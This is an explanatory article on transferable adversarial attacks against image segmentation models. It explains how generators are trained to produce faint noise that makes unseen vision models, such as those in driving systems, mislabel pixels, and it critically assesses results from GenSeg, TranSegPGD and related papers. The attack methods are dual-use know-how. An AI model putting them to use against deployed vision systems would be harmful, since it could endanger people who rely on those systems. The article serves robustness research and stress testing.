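# Generative adversarial attacks on image segmentation as a stress test for deployed vision systems

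## What is a transferable attack on a segmentation model?

An image segmentation model divides a picture into regions by assigning a label to every pixel, whereas a classifier gives one label to the whole picture. A street photograph of 2048 by 1024 pixels therefore needs about two million labels. Developers use segmentation models where the outlines of objects matter. *SegTrans* (Song, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) lists autonomous driving, medical image analysis and remote sensing as applications.

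An adversarial attack on a segmentation model is a deliberate change to the image, usually too faint for a person to notice, that makes the model mislabel many pixels. The attack transfers if a change computed on one model also causes errors in another. Transfer matters for security because the owner of a deployed system may keep its weights (the learned numbers that determine its output) private. An attacker without the weights has to compute the change on another model, and so does an outsider running a stress test, which is a deliberate attempt to make a system fail before someone else does.

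### Labelling a street scene

Much of the research uses Cityscapes, a collection of street images recorded from a moving car in 50 cities, most of them German (Cordts, Enzweiler and colleagues, 2016, *The Cityscapes Dataset for Semantic Urban Scene Understanding*). Annotators outlined the contents of 5,000 images by hand, taking more than an hour and a half per image. The benchmark scores models on 19 classes, such as road, sky, car and person. Suppose one of these images shows a road, a strip of sky, a pedestrian and two parked cars, one partly hidden behind the other.

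In a street scene with two adjacent cars and a pedestrian, semantic segmentation gives each pixel only a class, so the cars merge into a single patch of "car". Instance segmentation gives each car and the pedestrian a separate mask, and ignores the road and the sky. Panoptic segmentation gives every pixel a class, and also gives pixels on countable objects a number that tells one car from the other. Its segments can't overlap, though instance masks can. Kirillov, He and colleagues (2018) proposed this combined task in *Panoptic Segmentation*. They call countable objects "things" and shapeless regions, such as road or grass, "stuff".

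A segmentation model can only assign the labels it learned. A model trained on the Cityscapes dataset has 19 labels. Pascal VOC, another common dataset, has 20 object classes, and the broader ADE20K has 150. The kind of images and the set of labels together make up a model's domain.

### Scoring the labels

The usual score for semantic segmentation is intersection over union, or IoU. For each class it divides the pixels that the model labelled correctly by all the pixels that either the model or the annotator assigned to that class:

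IoU = TP / (TP + FP + FN)

For each class, true positives (TP) are the pixels the model labels correctly, false positives (FP) are the pixels it wrongly gives to the class, and false negatives (FN) are the pixels of the class that it misses. In a toy image of 100 pixels, 70 are road, 20 are car and 10 are person. The model mistakes five road pixels for car, five car pixels for road and five person pixels for road.

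| Class | TP | FP | FN | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Road | 65 | 10 | 5 | 65/80 = 81.3% |
| Car | 15 | 5 | 5 | 15/25 = 60.0% |
| Person | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5/10 = 50.0% |

Mean IoU, or mIoU, is the average of the IoU scores for each class, here 63.8%. A real benchmark such as Cityscapes adds up the pixel counts over the whole test set before computing each class's IoU. If an attack relabels the last five person pixels as road, the IoU for person falls to zero, the IoU for road slips to 65/85, and mIoU drops to 45.5%. Researchers may report this as a fall of 18.3 points or as a relative drop of 29%, which is the fall divided by the clean score. Both figures describe the same five-pixel change, and neither measures how much harm it would cause.

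Instance segmentation uses average precision (AP), which is high when the model finds the objects, outlines them closely and gives its correct masks more confidence than its false ones. Panoptic quality (PQ) counts a predicted segment as a match if its IoU with a true segment is above 0.5. It adds up the IoUs of the matches, then divides by the number of matches plus half the number of unmatched segments, both predicted and true.

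### The budget and the attacker's access

Attackers work under a limit, because anyone can ruin a model's output by painting over the picture. The usual limit is the perturbation budget, written ε: the most by which any pixel value may change. With a budget of 8/255, a value of 120 on the 0 to 255 scale may end up anywhere from 112 to 128. The attacker looks for the image x′ that makes the model's error as large as possible within that limit:

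maximise L(f(x′), y), subject to |x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ ε for every pixel value i

Here x is the clean image, y the correct labels, f the model and L the loss, which measures how far the model's output is from y. Budgets differ between studies. *GenSeg* (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, 2024), which presents a single attack method for all three kinds of segmentation, uses 8/255. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026), a review of more than a hundred transfer attacks on classifiers, uses 16/255. A score at one of these budgets is therefore a poor guide to a score at the other.

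The attacker's access to the model matters as much as the budget. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology defines a white-box attack as one made with full knowledge of the system, a black-box attack as one made with little or no knowledge, and a gray-box attack as anything in between (NIST, 2025). Researchers studying transfer use "black-box" more loosely, for any attack made without the target's weights. Zhang and colleagues use it even when they trained the attack on the same dataset as the target.

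A transfer attacker runs a white-box attack on a surrogate model, to which they have full access, and then submits the finished image to the target. Unlike some black-box attackers, they don't send the target trial images and adjust the noise after each answer. The finished image may not fool the target. Wang and colleagues used a standard ten-step attack on ResNet-50, a common image classifier, and it caused errors on 99.6% of the attacked images. The same images caused errors only 7.5% of the time on a vision transformer, which has a quite different internal design. A cruder one-step attack had a lower error rate on the surrogate, 49.2%, but a higher one on the transformer, 11.9%. An attack can succeed on the surrogate because its noise fits that model's peculiarities, and such noise has little effect on other models.

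Noise probably transfers between models because they have something in common. NIST cites several papers which found that separately trained models draw partly overlapping boundaries between classes. According to Song and colleagues, transfer is harder in segmentation because the models also rely on context. For example, a rider helps the model identify the motorcycle underneath, so noise that disturbs only the motorcycle may have little effect.

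### Three ways to make the noise

An iterative attack starts afresh with every image. The attacker runs the image through the surrogate, computes the direction in which each pixel value should move to increase the loss, takes a small step that way, trims whatever exceeds the budget, and repeats. In symbols, with step size α and with Π standing for the trimming:

xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α · sign(∇L(f(xₜ), y)))

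These attacks are strong in white-box tests. They need the surrogate model at every step, and their standard form also needs the correct labels.

A universal perturbation is one fixed pattern that the attacker adds to every image. The attacker computes it once and can then apply it with almost no further effort, but the pattern cannot adapt to individual images.

A generative attack trains a neural network, the generator, to adapt the noise to each image. Once trained, the generator turns any image into an attacked image in a single pass, with no surrogate and no labels. In *Generative Adversarial Perturbations* (2017), an early application to segmentation, Poursaeed, Katsman and colleagues attacked FCN-8s, an older segmentation model, on Cityscapes. Cordts and colleagues had measured 58% to 65% mIoU for the same architecture on clean images, depending on resolution and training data. With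 a noise budget of 10 steps on the 0 to 255 scale, a universal pattern reduced mIoU to 4.0%, and noise generated for each image reduced it to 2.1%. With a budget of 5, the figures were 12.8% and 6.9%, so adapting to the image helped more when the noise had to be fainter. In another test, one fixed pattern made the model reproduce a false label map, chosen in advance, with 92.1% accuracy.

These are white-box results, since the researchers trained each generator against the model it would attack. They show how much damage faint noise can do to a segmentation model, but they don't measure transfer. In the same paper, the researchers tested transfer between classifiers and found that it varied a good deal. A universal pattern trained on the classifier VGG-16 changed the output for 89.6% of images on the closely related VGG-19 and for 52.2% on the less similar ResNet-152.

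Generative attacks are also fast. Poursaeed and colleagues needed 0.13 to 0.34 seconds per street image, while one strong iterative attack on classifiers took several minutes per image. The gap is smaller for iterative attacks that take few steps, such as the five-step attacks in the comparison by Zhang and colleagues.

### How much the attacker does not know

"Black-box" attackers differ widely in how much they know about the target model, and results at one level of knowledge are weak evidence about another. The levels below are ordered so that each adds something the attacker lacks. The examples use two segmentation designs, PSPNet (2017) and Mask2Former (2022).

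| Unknown to the attacker | Still known | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Architecture, domain, task | Surrogate and target are both PSPNet, trained separately on street scenes |
| Architecture | Domain, task | The surrogate is PSPNet and the target is Mask2Former, both trained on street scenes |
| Domain | Task | The attacker trains on street scenes with 19 classes; the target learned everyday objects with 20 |
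| Task | Only that the target segments images | The attacker trains with panoptic labels; the target does instance segmentation |

Papers classify transfer in different ways. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), a review, separates transfer between models, between learning techniques and between tasks. Its first category covers models trained on the same dataset or on parts of it, so a target trained on different images and labels has no obvious place in the scheme. *Quantifying the Risk of Transferred Black Box Attacks* (2025) includes different training data in its definition, but groups it with different architectures. Zhang and colleagues treat a change of domain as a separate test, which they consider closer to real conditions because an attacker may have no access to the target's domain.

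Real attackers will often have partial knowledge of the target model's architecture or domain. Segmentation models generally consist of a backbone, which extracts features from the image, and a head, which turns the features into labels. The attacker's own model may share a backbone with the target even if the two have different names, in which case only part of the target's architecture is unknown. The domain may also be partly known. Someone attacking a car's camera knows that it films streets, but may not know which classes the manufacturer chose.

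### Deceiving a model and misleading a tester

In this field's papers, "deceiving" a model means only making it output wrong labels. The people who run a stress test risk being deceived in another sense, because the result may give them a false belief about the system.

Testers may wrongly believe that a system is safe because it withstood a weak attack. NIST describes a history of researchers publishing defences after testing them only against fairly weak attacks, and of stronger attacks then breaking those defences. It cites one team that bypassed 13 published defences and another that evaded 10 methods for detecting adversarial images, all of which had passed earlier tests because the attacks were poor. A failed transfer attack likewise does not show that the target is safe, since the surrogate may have been too unlike it.

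A tester can also make the opposite error, concluding that deployed systems are exposed because an attack does well on convenient research models. Some published results also seem to rest on uneven comparisons. When Wang and colleagues ran published attacks on classifiers under identical settings, some of the attacks failed to beat established baselines.

In the GenSeg paper, Zhang and colleagues trained generators on one dataset and tested them on models trained on another. In semantic segmentation, the relative drop in mIoU ranged from 28.4% to 45.7% across Pascal VOC, Cityscapes and ADE20K. For panoptic and instance segmentation, they report a range of 23% to 47%. They call this "sufficient to bring potential risks" to deployed models whose design and domain the attacker does not know.

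"Potential risks" is a cautious phrase, but it still requires a large inference from an experiment that did not attack any deployed system. The targets were research models trained on public datasets. The researchers knew which datasets these were, although they trained each generator on a different dataset from its target's. Whether the conclusion holds depends on what a drop of a quarter to a half in a benchmark score means for a system in use, and on whether a handful of public datasets can represent a domain that the tester does not know.

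## How does a generator learn to produce attacks?

To train a generator, an attacker needs a stock of ordinary images and a surrogate model with frozen weights. Only the generator's weights change during training. Each step runs as follows:

1. The attacker takes a small batch of clean images x.
2. The generator G turns each image into a new one, G(x), which may differ from the original by any amount.
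3. A projection brings every pixel value that strayed too far back to within ε of the original. The result is the attacked image x′.
4. The surrogate processes x′ and, in most methods, the clean image x as well.
5. A loss function turns the surrogate's response into a single number, which is low when the attack works well.
6. The training software traces that number back through the surrogate and the projection, works out how each of the generator's weights affected it, and adjusts the weights slightly so that the loss falls.

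In symbols, with θ for the generator's weights, P for the projection, f for the surrogate and α for the step size:

θ ← θ − α · ∇L(f(x), f(x′)), where x′ = P(G(x)) and the gradient is with respect to θ

Training a generator uses the same kind of gradient as an iterative attack, but the gradient changes the generator's weights instead of the pixels of one image. The same weights are used for every image, so the generator learns a general rule for making noise.

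Many papers call the frozen surrogate a "discriminator". The name comes from generative adversarial networks (GANs), in which two networks train against each other and the discriminator learns to tell generated images from real ones. In a generative attack, the surrogate never changes, so the two networks don't train against each other. Poursaeed and colleagues tried adding the loss from a GAN-style discriminator to their own, and the results got worse.

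The generator's design comes from networks that translate images from one style into another. The generator shrinks the image, passes it through a series of residual blocks (groups of layers that each add a correction to their input) and enlarges it again. Most later generators have kept this design, and the methods differ mainly in the loss used for training.

### Holding a pixel to the budget

The GenSeg attack of Zhang and colleagues uses this projection:

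x′ = Clip( min( x + ε, max( W ∗ G(x), x − ε ) ) )

W is a slight Gaussian blur, and Clip keeps the result within the range of valid pixel values. The examples below use a budget of 8/255, with values on the 0 to 255 scale:

| Original value | Generator's output after the blur | Calculation | Final value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 120 | 190 | min(128, max(190, 112)) | 128 |
| 120 | 117 | min(128, max(117, 112)) | 117 |
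| 120 | 40 | min(128, max(40, 112)) | 112 |
| 250 | 270 | min(258, max(270, 242)) = 258, then Clip | 255 |

In the last row, 258 is within the budget but isn't a valid pixel value, so Clip lowers it to 255. The blur discourages the generator from relying on very fine speckle. It has to come before the limit, since blurring the finished image could push pixels near sharp edges outside the budget.

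When values are cut off in this way, a pixel at its limit contributes nothing to the generator's next update, because a small change in the generator's output no longer changes that pixel. Poursaeed and colleagues use a generator that outputs only the noise, and they instead scale the whole pattern down until its largest value fits the budget. If the largest value is 40 and the budget is 8, every value shrinks to a fifth, and a pixel that would have changed by 5 changes by 1. Scaling preserves the shape of the pattern, but a single extreme value can weaken the noise everywhere else.

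### Losses on the surrogate's output

In their *Generative Adversarial Perturbations*, Poursaeed and colleagues trained the generator on the surrogate's final answer. Their loss for making the model wrong in any way at all was:

L = −log H(f(x′), y)

H is the cross-entropy, which grows as the surrogate gives the correct labels less probability. For segmentation, y is the label map of the whole image. Steering the surrogate towards the label it gave the lowest probability worked about as well and needs no correct labels.

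A generator can be trained against several surrogates at once by summing their losses. A universal pattern trained on the classifiers VGG-16 and VGG-19 together changed the output of ResNet-152 for 54.1% of images. Adding VGG-19, which is closely related to VGG-16, raised this rate by only 1.9 percentage points over training on VGG-16 alone.

Cross-entropy has a weakness as a training signal, which Naseer, Khan and colleagues, in *Cross-Domain Transferability of Adversarial Perturbations* (2019), set out to fix. Its gradient with respect to the score of the correct class is p − 1, where p is the probability that the surrogate still gives that class. While the surrogate remains confident, p is close to 1 and the gradient is close to zero, so the generator gets almost no guidance. Their "relativistic" loss uses the change in the scores instead:

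maximise H(f(x′) − f(x), y)

Suppose a surrogate with two classes gives a clean image a score of 10 for the correct class and 0 for the other, and the attack has so far lowered the 10 to 8. The surrogate still gives the correct class a probability of 99.97%, so the gradient of the ordinary loss has a size of only 0.0003. The relativistic loss instead computes probabilities from the changes in the scores, −2 and 0. The correct class then has a probability of 12%, and the gradient has a size of 0.88, more than 2,000 times as large.

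The new loss helped attacks transfer to classifiers other than the one used in training. Naseer and colleagues trained generators on paintings, with a ResNet-152 classifier as the surrogate, and measured the fooling rate, which is the share of images whose label changes under attack. On four other classifiers, the fooling rate was 7 to 9 percentage points higher with the new loss than with plain cross-entropy. On DenseNet-121, for example, it rose from 66.5% to 75.2%.

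They also changed the training images, using paintings, comics and chest X-rays as well as photographs. They used the surrogate's predictions as labels, so the images needed no annotation. They report that generators trained on these unrelated pictures had fooling rates of up to about 99% on ordinary photographs. But that figure depends on the surrogate, and their strongest surrogates had been trained on the same collection as the targets, ImageNet, which has 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 classes. In a stricter test, the surrogate was ChexNet, a network that diagnoses pneumonia from X-rays. With a budget of 10, a generator trained on paintings against ChexNet changed the label of 47.1% of photographs on the classifier VGG-19, compared with 23.6% for random noise of the same size. With paintings and the ImageNet surrogate, the rate on VGG-19 was 85.9%. Having a surrogate that resembles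 the target apparently matters more to an attacker than having the target's kind of images.

### Attacking features instead of labels

A network computes features before it computes labels. Each layer produces a set of maps that record how strongly some pattern appears at each place in the image. Nakka and Salzmann, in *Learning Transferable Adversarial Perturbations* (2021), cut the surrogate off at a middle layer and trained the generator to move its features as far as possible from where they had been:

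maximise ‖F(x) − F(x′)‖²

At that layer, F(x) denotes the features of the clean image and F(x′) denotes the features of the attacked image. The formula contains no label, so again the training images need no annotation.

The attack targets a network's middle layers because their filters, which respond to textures and similar patterns, looked much alike across architectures and tasks in visualisations of several networks. Filters near the input respond to colours and edges, and disturbing them takes strong noise. Filters near the output respond to whole objects, and they differ from one network and one task to the next.

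An output loss only requires the noise to push the image across the surrogate's decision boundary, the line on which two labels score equally. The easiest way across may depend on a quirk of the surrogate's last layers. Another model's boundary lies elsewhere, so the same noise may leave the image on the correct side. A feature loss trains the generator to produce noise that disturbs the measurements from which the labels are computed. If the target relies on similar measurements, its later layers receive bad input wherever its boundaries are.

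This argument holds only if the target computes features like the surrogate's and its later layers depend on the features that the noise disturbs. Similar-looking filters are indirect evidence of either condition.

A comparison in the same paper gives more direct support. Nakka and Salzmann trained three generators against VGG-16 with a budget of 10, one with each type of loss:

| Loss | Fooling rate on VGG-16 itself | Average on four other classifiers |
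|---|---|---|
| Output loss (Poursaeed and colleagues) | 99.9% | 55.5% |
| Relativistic loss (Naseer and colleagues) | 99.8% | 58.5% |
| Feature loss (Nakka and Salzmann) | 99.3% | 71.6% |

All three attacks were nearly perfect on the surrogate, where the feature loss was marginally the weakest. The gap appears only on the other classifiers, so it must come from better transfer rather than a stronger attack overall. Averaged over five surrogates, the three losses reached 73.5%, 76.5% and 86.8% on unseen classifiers.

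All these classifiers were convolutional networks trained on ImageNet, so some of what they share may come from that data. Generators trained on chest X-rays did much worse than those trained on paintings or comics, whichever loss they used.

### Changing the generator's inner layers

These methods changed only the loss, not the generator's internal workings. In *Semantic Structure-Aware Generative Attacks for Enhanced Adversarial Transferability*, Jeong, Yang and colleagues (2025) studied how the noise forms inside the generator. The work later appeared at ICLR, a machine learning conference, as *Improving Black-Box Generative Attacks via Generator Semantic Consistency* (2026).

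Their generator has six residual blocks. They grouped each block's features into foreground and background and measured how well this grouping overlapped (IoU) with the object's true outline. The attack they built on lowers the similarity between clean and attacked features in a middle layer of VGG-16. With that attack, the overlap fell from 36.2% in the early blocks to 30.2% in the late ones. They suspected that a generator that loses the object's outline scatters noise over the background, where it does less damage to other models.

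Their remedy is to train two copies of the generator. The student learns by gradient as usual. The teacher, an idea taken from an earlier method called Mean Teacher, is a running average of the student's past weights:

teacher ← 0.999 · teacher + 0.001 · student

Because the teacher moves so slowly, the jitter of individual training steps largely averages out. An extra loss then keeps the student's features in the first two blocks close to the teacher's:

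L = L_attack + 0.7 · Σ w · max(0, τ − cos(student's features, teacher's features))

The sum runs over the two blocks, and training also sets their weights w. The loss is zero once the cosine similarity passes the threshold τ, so the early features can still change a little but can't drift far. The preprint calls this feature distillation, and the published version calls it self-feature consistency. After training, the attacker keeps the teacher, which runs at the same speed as an ordinary generator.

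The gain on segmentation is small. Jeong and colleagues tested two models that average 74.1% mIoU on clean Cityscapes images. With a budget of 10, the attack they built on reduced this to 24.8%, and their additions reduced it further to 23.4%. The gain was larger with a U-Net, a different generator design, where the additions lowered the score from 26.8% to 23.4%.

Their own tests also raise some doubts about whether steadier outlines explain why the method helps. Applying the extra loss to the late blocks gave a slightly lower segmentation score, 22.8%, than applying it to the early ones, although the early blocks were the better choice for classifiers. Adding the loss to Nakka and Salzmann's attack made the overlap with the object's outline vary more from block to block, yet the attack grew stronger.

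The underlying attack was trained on ordinary photographs, with an image classifier as its surrogate. It still cut the scores of segmentation models that label street scenes by about two thirds, which is hard to explain unless the two kinds of model share features.

### GenSeg's objective

Zhang and colleagues also attack features, but adapt the loss to segmentation, where every pixel has a label. Their surrogate is a frozen ResNet-50 encoder, a network that outputs features but no labels. They take features from three depths, combine them and enlarge them to the size of the image, so that each pixel j has its own feature vector.

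Each training step involves three versions of an image: the clean one, the attacked one, and an attacked version of a slightly altered copy. F, F′ and F̃′ stand for their features. The total loss gives equal weight to two parts:

L = ½ · L_MA + ½ · L_PO

L_MA, the mutual agreement loss, measures how much the attacked features still agree with the clean ones. At each pixel a softmax function turns the two feature vectors into probability distributions, P for the clean image and Q for the attacked one. The Jensen-Shannon divergence measures how far apart they are:

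D_JS(P, Q) = ½ · KL(P ‖ M) + ½ · KL(Q ‖ M), with M halfway between P and Q

KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how badly one distribution stands in for another. It gives a different answer when P and Q change places and has no upper limit. The Jensen-Shannon version is symmetric and runs from 0, for identical distributions, to 1. The loss for the attacked image is then an average over all N pixels:

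L_orig = (1/N) · Σ wⱼ · (1 − D_JS at pixel j), with wⱼ = cos(Fⱼ, F′ⱼ)

The weight wⱼ is the cosine similarity between the clean and attacked features at that pixel, so it is high where the attack has had little effect. Suppose the features at one pixel have barely changed, with a weight of 0.95 and a divergence of 0.05, while those at another have changed a lot, with a weight of 0.30 and a divergence of 0.60. The pixels contribute 0.90 and 0.12 to the sum, so the first makes up 88% of it. Without the weights, they would contribute 0.95 and 0.40, and the first pixel's share would be 70%. The weights therefore focus training on pixels the attack has barely changed. This suits segmentation because an attack that completely ruins a few regions still leaves most of the label map intact.

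The altered copy has a loss of the same form, which compares F̃′ with F, and L_MA is the sum of the two losses. Zhang and colleagues make the copy by adding random Gaussian noise. Training on this copy should produce attacks that survive small changes to the input. They avoid shifting or rotating the copy because its pixels have to line up with those of the original.

L_PO, the prototype obfuscating loss, uses the correct label map. A prototype is the average feature vector of all the pixels in one class. In the street scene with a road, two cars and a pedestrian, the road, the cars and the pedestrian would each have one. The loss has two terms:

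L_intra = the average similarity between each pixel's features and the prototype of its own class

L_inter = 1 − the average similarity between the prototypes of different classes

Both use cosine similarity, and training lowers both. A lower L_intra makes the pixels of a car less like a typical car. A lower L_inter makes the typical car more like the typical road. A segmentation head that separates classes by their features then has less to go on. (The published formulas use the symbol for the clean image's features here. Those do not depend on the generator, so the terms can only train it if they use the attacked image's features.)

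The prototypes also let GenSeg cover three kinds of segmentation with a single method. The formula pools all the masks of a class, so the two cars share one prototype and the loss doesn't distinguish between them. For the loss, semantic, instance and panoptic labels therefore differ only in the classes they cover. On Cityscapes, the panoptic and semantic labels cover the same 19 classes, so by these formulas a generator trained on either gets practically the same signal.

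### Which parts of the objective matter

Zhang and colleagues tested the parts by changing them and retraining. They trained the generator on Cityscapes and attacked three models trained on the same dataset: PSPNet for semantic segmentation, Yolact for instance segmentation and Mask2Former for panoptic segmentation. The table shows how many points each target lost, so higher numbers mean a stronger attack.

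| Version of GenSeg | mIoU lost (PSPNet) | AP lost (Yolact) | PQ lost (Mask2Former) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full objective | 55.4 | 17.6 | 37.6 |
| Equal pixel weights | 43.5 | 12.2 | 31.1 |
| No altered copy | 45.7 | 13.5 | 30.5 |
| Cosine similarity in place of Jensen-Shannon | 48.0 | 15.2 | 30.9 |
| Mutual agreement loss only | 47.1 | 15.4 | 34.8 |
| Prototype losses only | 33.0 | 9.8 | 20.7 |
| Features from one depth only (the best for mIoU) | 48.8 | 17.0 | 33.2 |

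Making the pixel weights equal weakens the attack by 11.9 points of mIoU, more than the 8.3 points from leaving out both prototype losses. The prototype losses seem to work much better together. Adding only L_intra to the mutual agreement loss gains 0.6 points and adding only L_inter gains 2.4, but adding both gains 8.3. Zhang and colleagues don't explain this jump. The table gives one figure per version and no spread over repeated training runs, so some of the smaller differences could be chance.

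The results for feature depth only loosely support using middle layers. Of the three depths tested alone, the middle one worked best, lowering PSPNet's score by 48.8 points, compared with 44.0 for the shallower one and 47.3 for the deeper one. Combining all three worked much better than using any one alone. For the altered copy, the type of change mattered less than having one. Dark specks lowered PSPNet's score by 54.7 points, and a change of brightness curve lowered it by 52.5.

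These tests are flawed as evidence about unseen models because Zhang and colleagues used them to choose GenSeg's settings, and the same target models reappear in their main comparisons with other attacks. Yolact's loss of 17.6 points and Mask2Former's loss of 37.6 appear in both sets of results. A real attacker can't tune an attack by checking the target's score. Tuning on the targets may have given GenSeg only a slight advantage, since Mask R-CNN, an instance segmentation model that wasn't used in the tuning, lost 17.1 points. Still, choosing the settings on one group of models and reporting results on another would be cleaner.

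### What the attacker still needs

A finished generator needs nothing but the image it is to attack. Training it takes images, a surrogate and, for GenSeg, correct label maps.

Of the things a generator needs for training, images are the easiest to get. In tests by Nakka and Salzmann, the fooling rate stopped improving at around 5,000 training images with all three losses. The 2,975 training images in Cityscapes were enough for Poursaeed and colleagues. GenSeg trains for 100 passes over the data. Zhang and colleagues trained a separate generator for each dataset and each task.

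Label maps are expensive to make, but anyone can use the ones in a public dataset. An attacker with unlabelled images could also drop the prototype losses, the only part of GenSeg that uses label maps. Based on the figures above, the attack would then lose about 8 of the 55 points on PSPNet.

GenSeg trains without a complete segmentation model, but its frozen ResNet-50 fills the same role as a surrogate in the training loop, and the generator learns only what disturbs that network's features. Zhang and colleagues still describe GenSeg as independent of any source model, and their tables show "N/A" where they list surrogates for the other attacks.

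The encoder's training data therefore matters, but the paper says only that the encoder was "pre-trained". Ready-made ResNet-50 weights usually come from training on ImageNet, and developers of segmentation models commonly fine-tune such weights. If the encoder and the targets both started from ImageNet weights, their features may have been closely related from the start, and the attack would owe part of its success to that shared origin. If the encoder was instead trained on Cityscapes or another of the test datasets, the attacker would have known even more about the target's domain.

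The targets for instance and panoptic segmentation all had ResNet-50 backbones, the same design as the encoder, which could have made them unusually easy to attack. But when Zhang and colleagues used Swin-S, a transformer with a very different design, as the encoder, the attack became slightly stronger. PSPNet lost 56.1 points, Yolact lost 17.7 and Mask2Former lost 38.8. So the attack does not seem to need an encoder of the same design as the target's backbone. Common training data remains a possible explanation for the attack's success, since both encoders may have learned from the same images.

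Jeong and colleagues used an image classifier to show that the surrogate need not be a segmentation model. *A generative victim model for segmentation* (2026) uses a model derived from image generation instead. These options make a surrogate easier to find but leave open what it has in common with the target. To settle that for GenSeg, someone would have to train it with an encoder that had learned from unrelated images, as Naseer and colleagues did for classifiers with their X-ray network.

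## Do the attacks work on models the attacker has not seen?

The simplest test of transfer keeps the domain fixed and changes only the model. The surrogate and target models learn the same classes from the same dataset, so unfamiliar images or labels can't explain a failed attack. Few real attackers would know the target's training data so well, so these results overestimate what most real attackers could achieve.

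### GenSeg on Pascal VOC

Zhang and colleagues trained a GenSeg generator on Pascal VOC with a budget of 8/255 and tested it on seven segmentation models trained on the same dataset. Each model combines one of three designs (PSPNet, DeepLabv3 or Mask2Former) with either a ResNet backbone, which is a convolutional network with 50 or 101 layers, or a Swin transformer backbone in size T or S. For comparison, they ran four iterative attacks on three surrogates and tested the resulting images on the other models. The table gives the loss in mIoU points from GenSeg and the largest loss from any of these transferred attacks.

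| Target model | Clean mIoU | Largest loss from a transferred iterative attack | Loss from GenSeg |
|---|---|---|---|
| PSPNet, ResNet-50 | 76.7 | 32.8 | 53.5 |
| PSPNet, ResNet-101 | 78.4 | 34.0 | 47.9 |
| DeepLabv3, ResNet-50 | 76.1 | 30.5 | 53.3 |
| DeepLabv3, ResNet-101 | 78.7 | 26.1 | 51.8 |
| Mask2Former, ResNet-101 | 80.4 | 28.6 | 46.0 |
| Mask2Former, Swin-T | 82.1 | 35.9 | 56.2 |
| Mask2Former, Swin-S | 82.5 | 14.8 | 50.1 |

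GenSeg lowered the models' scores by 46 to 56 points, to between 23 and 34. The transferred iterative attacks lowered scores by 7 to 36 points, depending on the attack and the pair of models. The same attacks lowered scores by 44 to 75 points on the surrogate models they were computed on. GenSeg was most successful against a Swin transformer, although its own encoder was a ResNet-50.

The gap was even wider for instance and panoptic segmentation, which Zhang and colleagues tested on Cityscapes. Four instance segmentation models had AP scores of 25 to 37 on clean images. GenSeg lowered those scores by 16 to 25 points, while a transferred iterative attack lowered them by at most 10. Four panoptic models had PQ scores of 55 to 64 on clean images. GenSeg lowered those by 32 to 43 points, compared with at most 15 for a transferred iterative attack.

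### Were the rival attacks too weak?

Zhang and colleagues ran each iterative attack for only five steps, which they describe as a balance between strength and speed. The semantic segmentation comparison also favoured GenSeg because none of the four other attacks was built to transfer. SegPGD, for example, gives extra weight to the pixels that the surrogate still labels correctly, which helps it ruin the surrogate's whole label map quickly. He, Zhang and colleagues (2023) found in *Transferable Attack for Semantic Segmentation* that specialising in this way can hurt transfer. They computed ten-step attacks on a DeepLabv3 model with a ResNet-50 and tested them on a DeepLabv3+ model with a ResNet-101. PGD, the standard iterative attack, lowered the target's mIoU to 42.3, while SegPGD lowered it only to 56.6 and DAG, also compared with GenSeg, only to 62.7.

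*TranSegPGD* (Jia, Gu and colleagues, 2023) provides a closer check. It uses the same dataset and budget as Zhang and colleagues, and several of the same model designs, but runs its attacks for 20 steps. It also tests MI-FGSM, a momentum attack that other researchers had developed for classifiers. MI-FGSM follows a running average of past gradients instead of just the latest one, so the noise depends less on the surrogate's response at any single step. In every column of this table except the last, the surrogate is PSPNet with a ResNet-50.

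| Target model | SegPGD, 5 steps (Zhang and colleagues) | SegPGD, 20 steps (Jia and colleagues) | Momentum attack, 20 steps (Jia and colleagues) | GenSeg |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PSPNet, ResNet-101 | 21.9 | 42.4 | 49.4 | 47.9 |
| DeepLabv3, ResNet-101 | 16.8 | 42.2 | 47.9 | 51.8 |
| DeepLabv3, ResNet-50 | 26.3 | 75.8 | 72.3 | 53.3 |

When Jia and colleagues ran the same attack, the targets lost about two to three times as many points. Their momentum attack roughly matched GenSeg on the two ResNet-101 targets and did far more damage to the DeepLabv3 model that shared the surrogate's backbone design.

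The two groups trained or downloaded their models separately, so differences of a few points mean little. The number of steps may not explain the whole gap. Song and colleagues found that their SegTrans attack gained little after five steps. Plain PGD with ten steps also transferred well, both in their tests and in those of He and colleagues. On Pascal VOC, PGD attacks made with a ResNet-50 surrogate lowered the score of a ResNet-101 target by about 38 points in one paper and 36 in the other. For similar pairs, the rival attacks in the GenSeg paper lowered it by 12 to 24 points. Three groups thus found that ordinary iterative attacks transfer considerably better than the GenSeg comparison suggests.

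GenSeg's advantage looks more certain against transformers. Jia and colleagues' best momentum attack lowered SegFormer's score by 35 points and Segmenter's by 25, while GenSeg lowered the Swin models' scores by 50 and 56 points. However, these are different transformers, and none of these papers tested GenSeg and a well-tuned momentum attack on the same ones.

GenSeg's generator trained on the targets' own dataset, with its label maps. This does not seem unfair to the iterative attacks, because their surrogates learned from the same dataset and the attacks normally use the correct labels of the image they are attacking. On ResNet models, GenSeg's clearest advantage is therefore convenience, since it does about as much damage as a good iterative attack in one pass and without the image's labels.

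### Attacks designed to transfer

Researchers had been trying for some years before SegTrans to make iterative segmentation attacks transfer between models. Gu and colleagues (2021) developed an early method, dynamic scaling, according to He and colleagues. Gu's group attributed poor transfer to the way segmentation models recognise objects at several sizes, and varied the scale of the image while computing the noise.

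He and colleagues instead borrowed three techniques from attacks on classifiers. They used a form of momentum, randomly resized and padded the image, and smoothed the gradient so that the noise would depend less on exact positions. Together, these reduced the ResNet-101 target from about 78 to 20 mIoU, less than half its score under plain PGD. An older model with a VGG-16 backbone lost less, falling from about 65 to 31.

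Transfer was also much stronger in one direction than the other. Plain PGD computed on the VGG model reduced the ResNet-50 model's mIoU from about 75 to 20, but PGD computed on the ResNet-50 model reduced the VGG model's mIoU only from 65 to 57. A tester who tried only one direction could reach a very different conclusion about how similar the two models are than one who tried the other.

Jia and colleagues designed TranSegPGD specifically for segmentation. It starts like SegPGD, then shifts the weight to pixels where the surrogate's output has moved furthest from its output on the clean image, on the idea that any model will find these pixels hard to label. On the two ResNet-101 targets, it did about 2 points more damage than plain PGD, whereas switching from PGD to the momentum attack, a general-purpose technique from classifiers, added 6 to 7.

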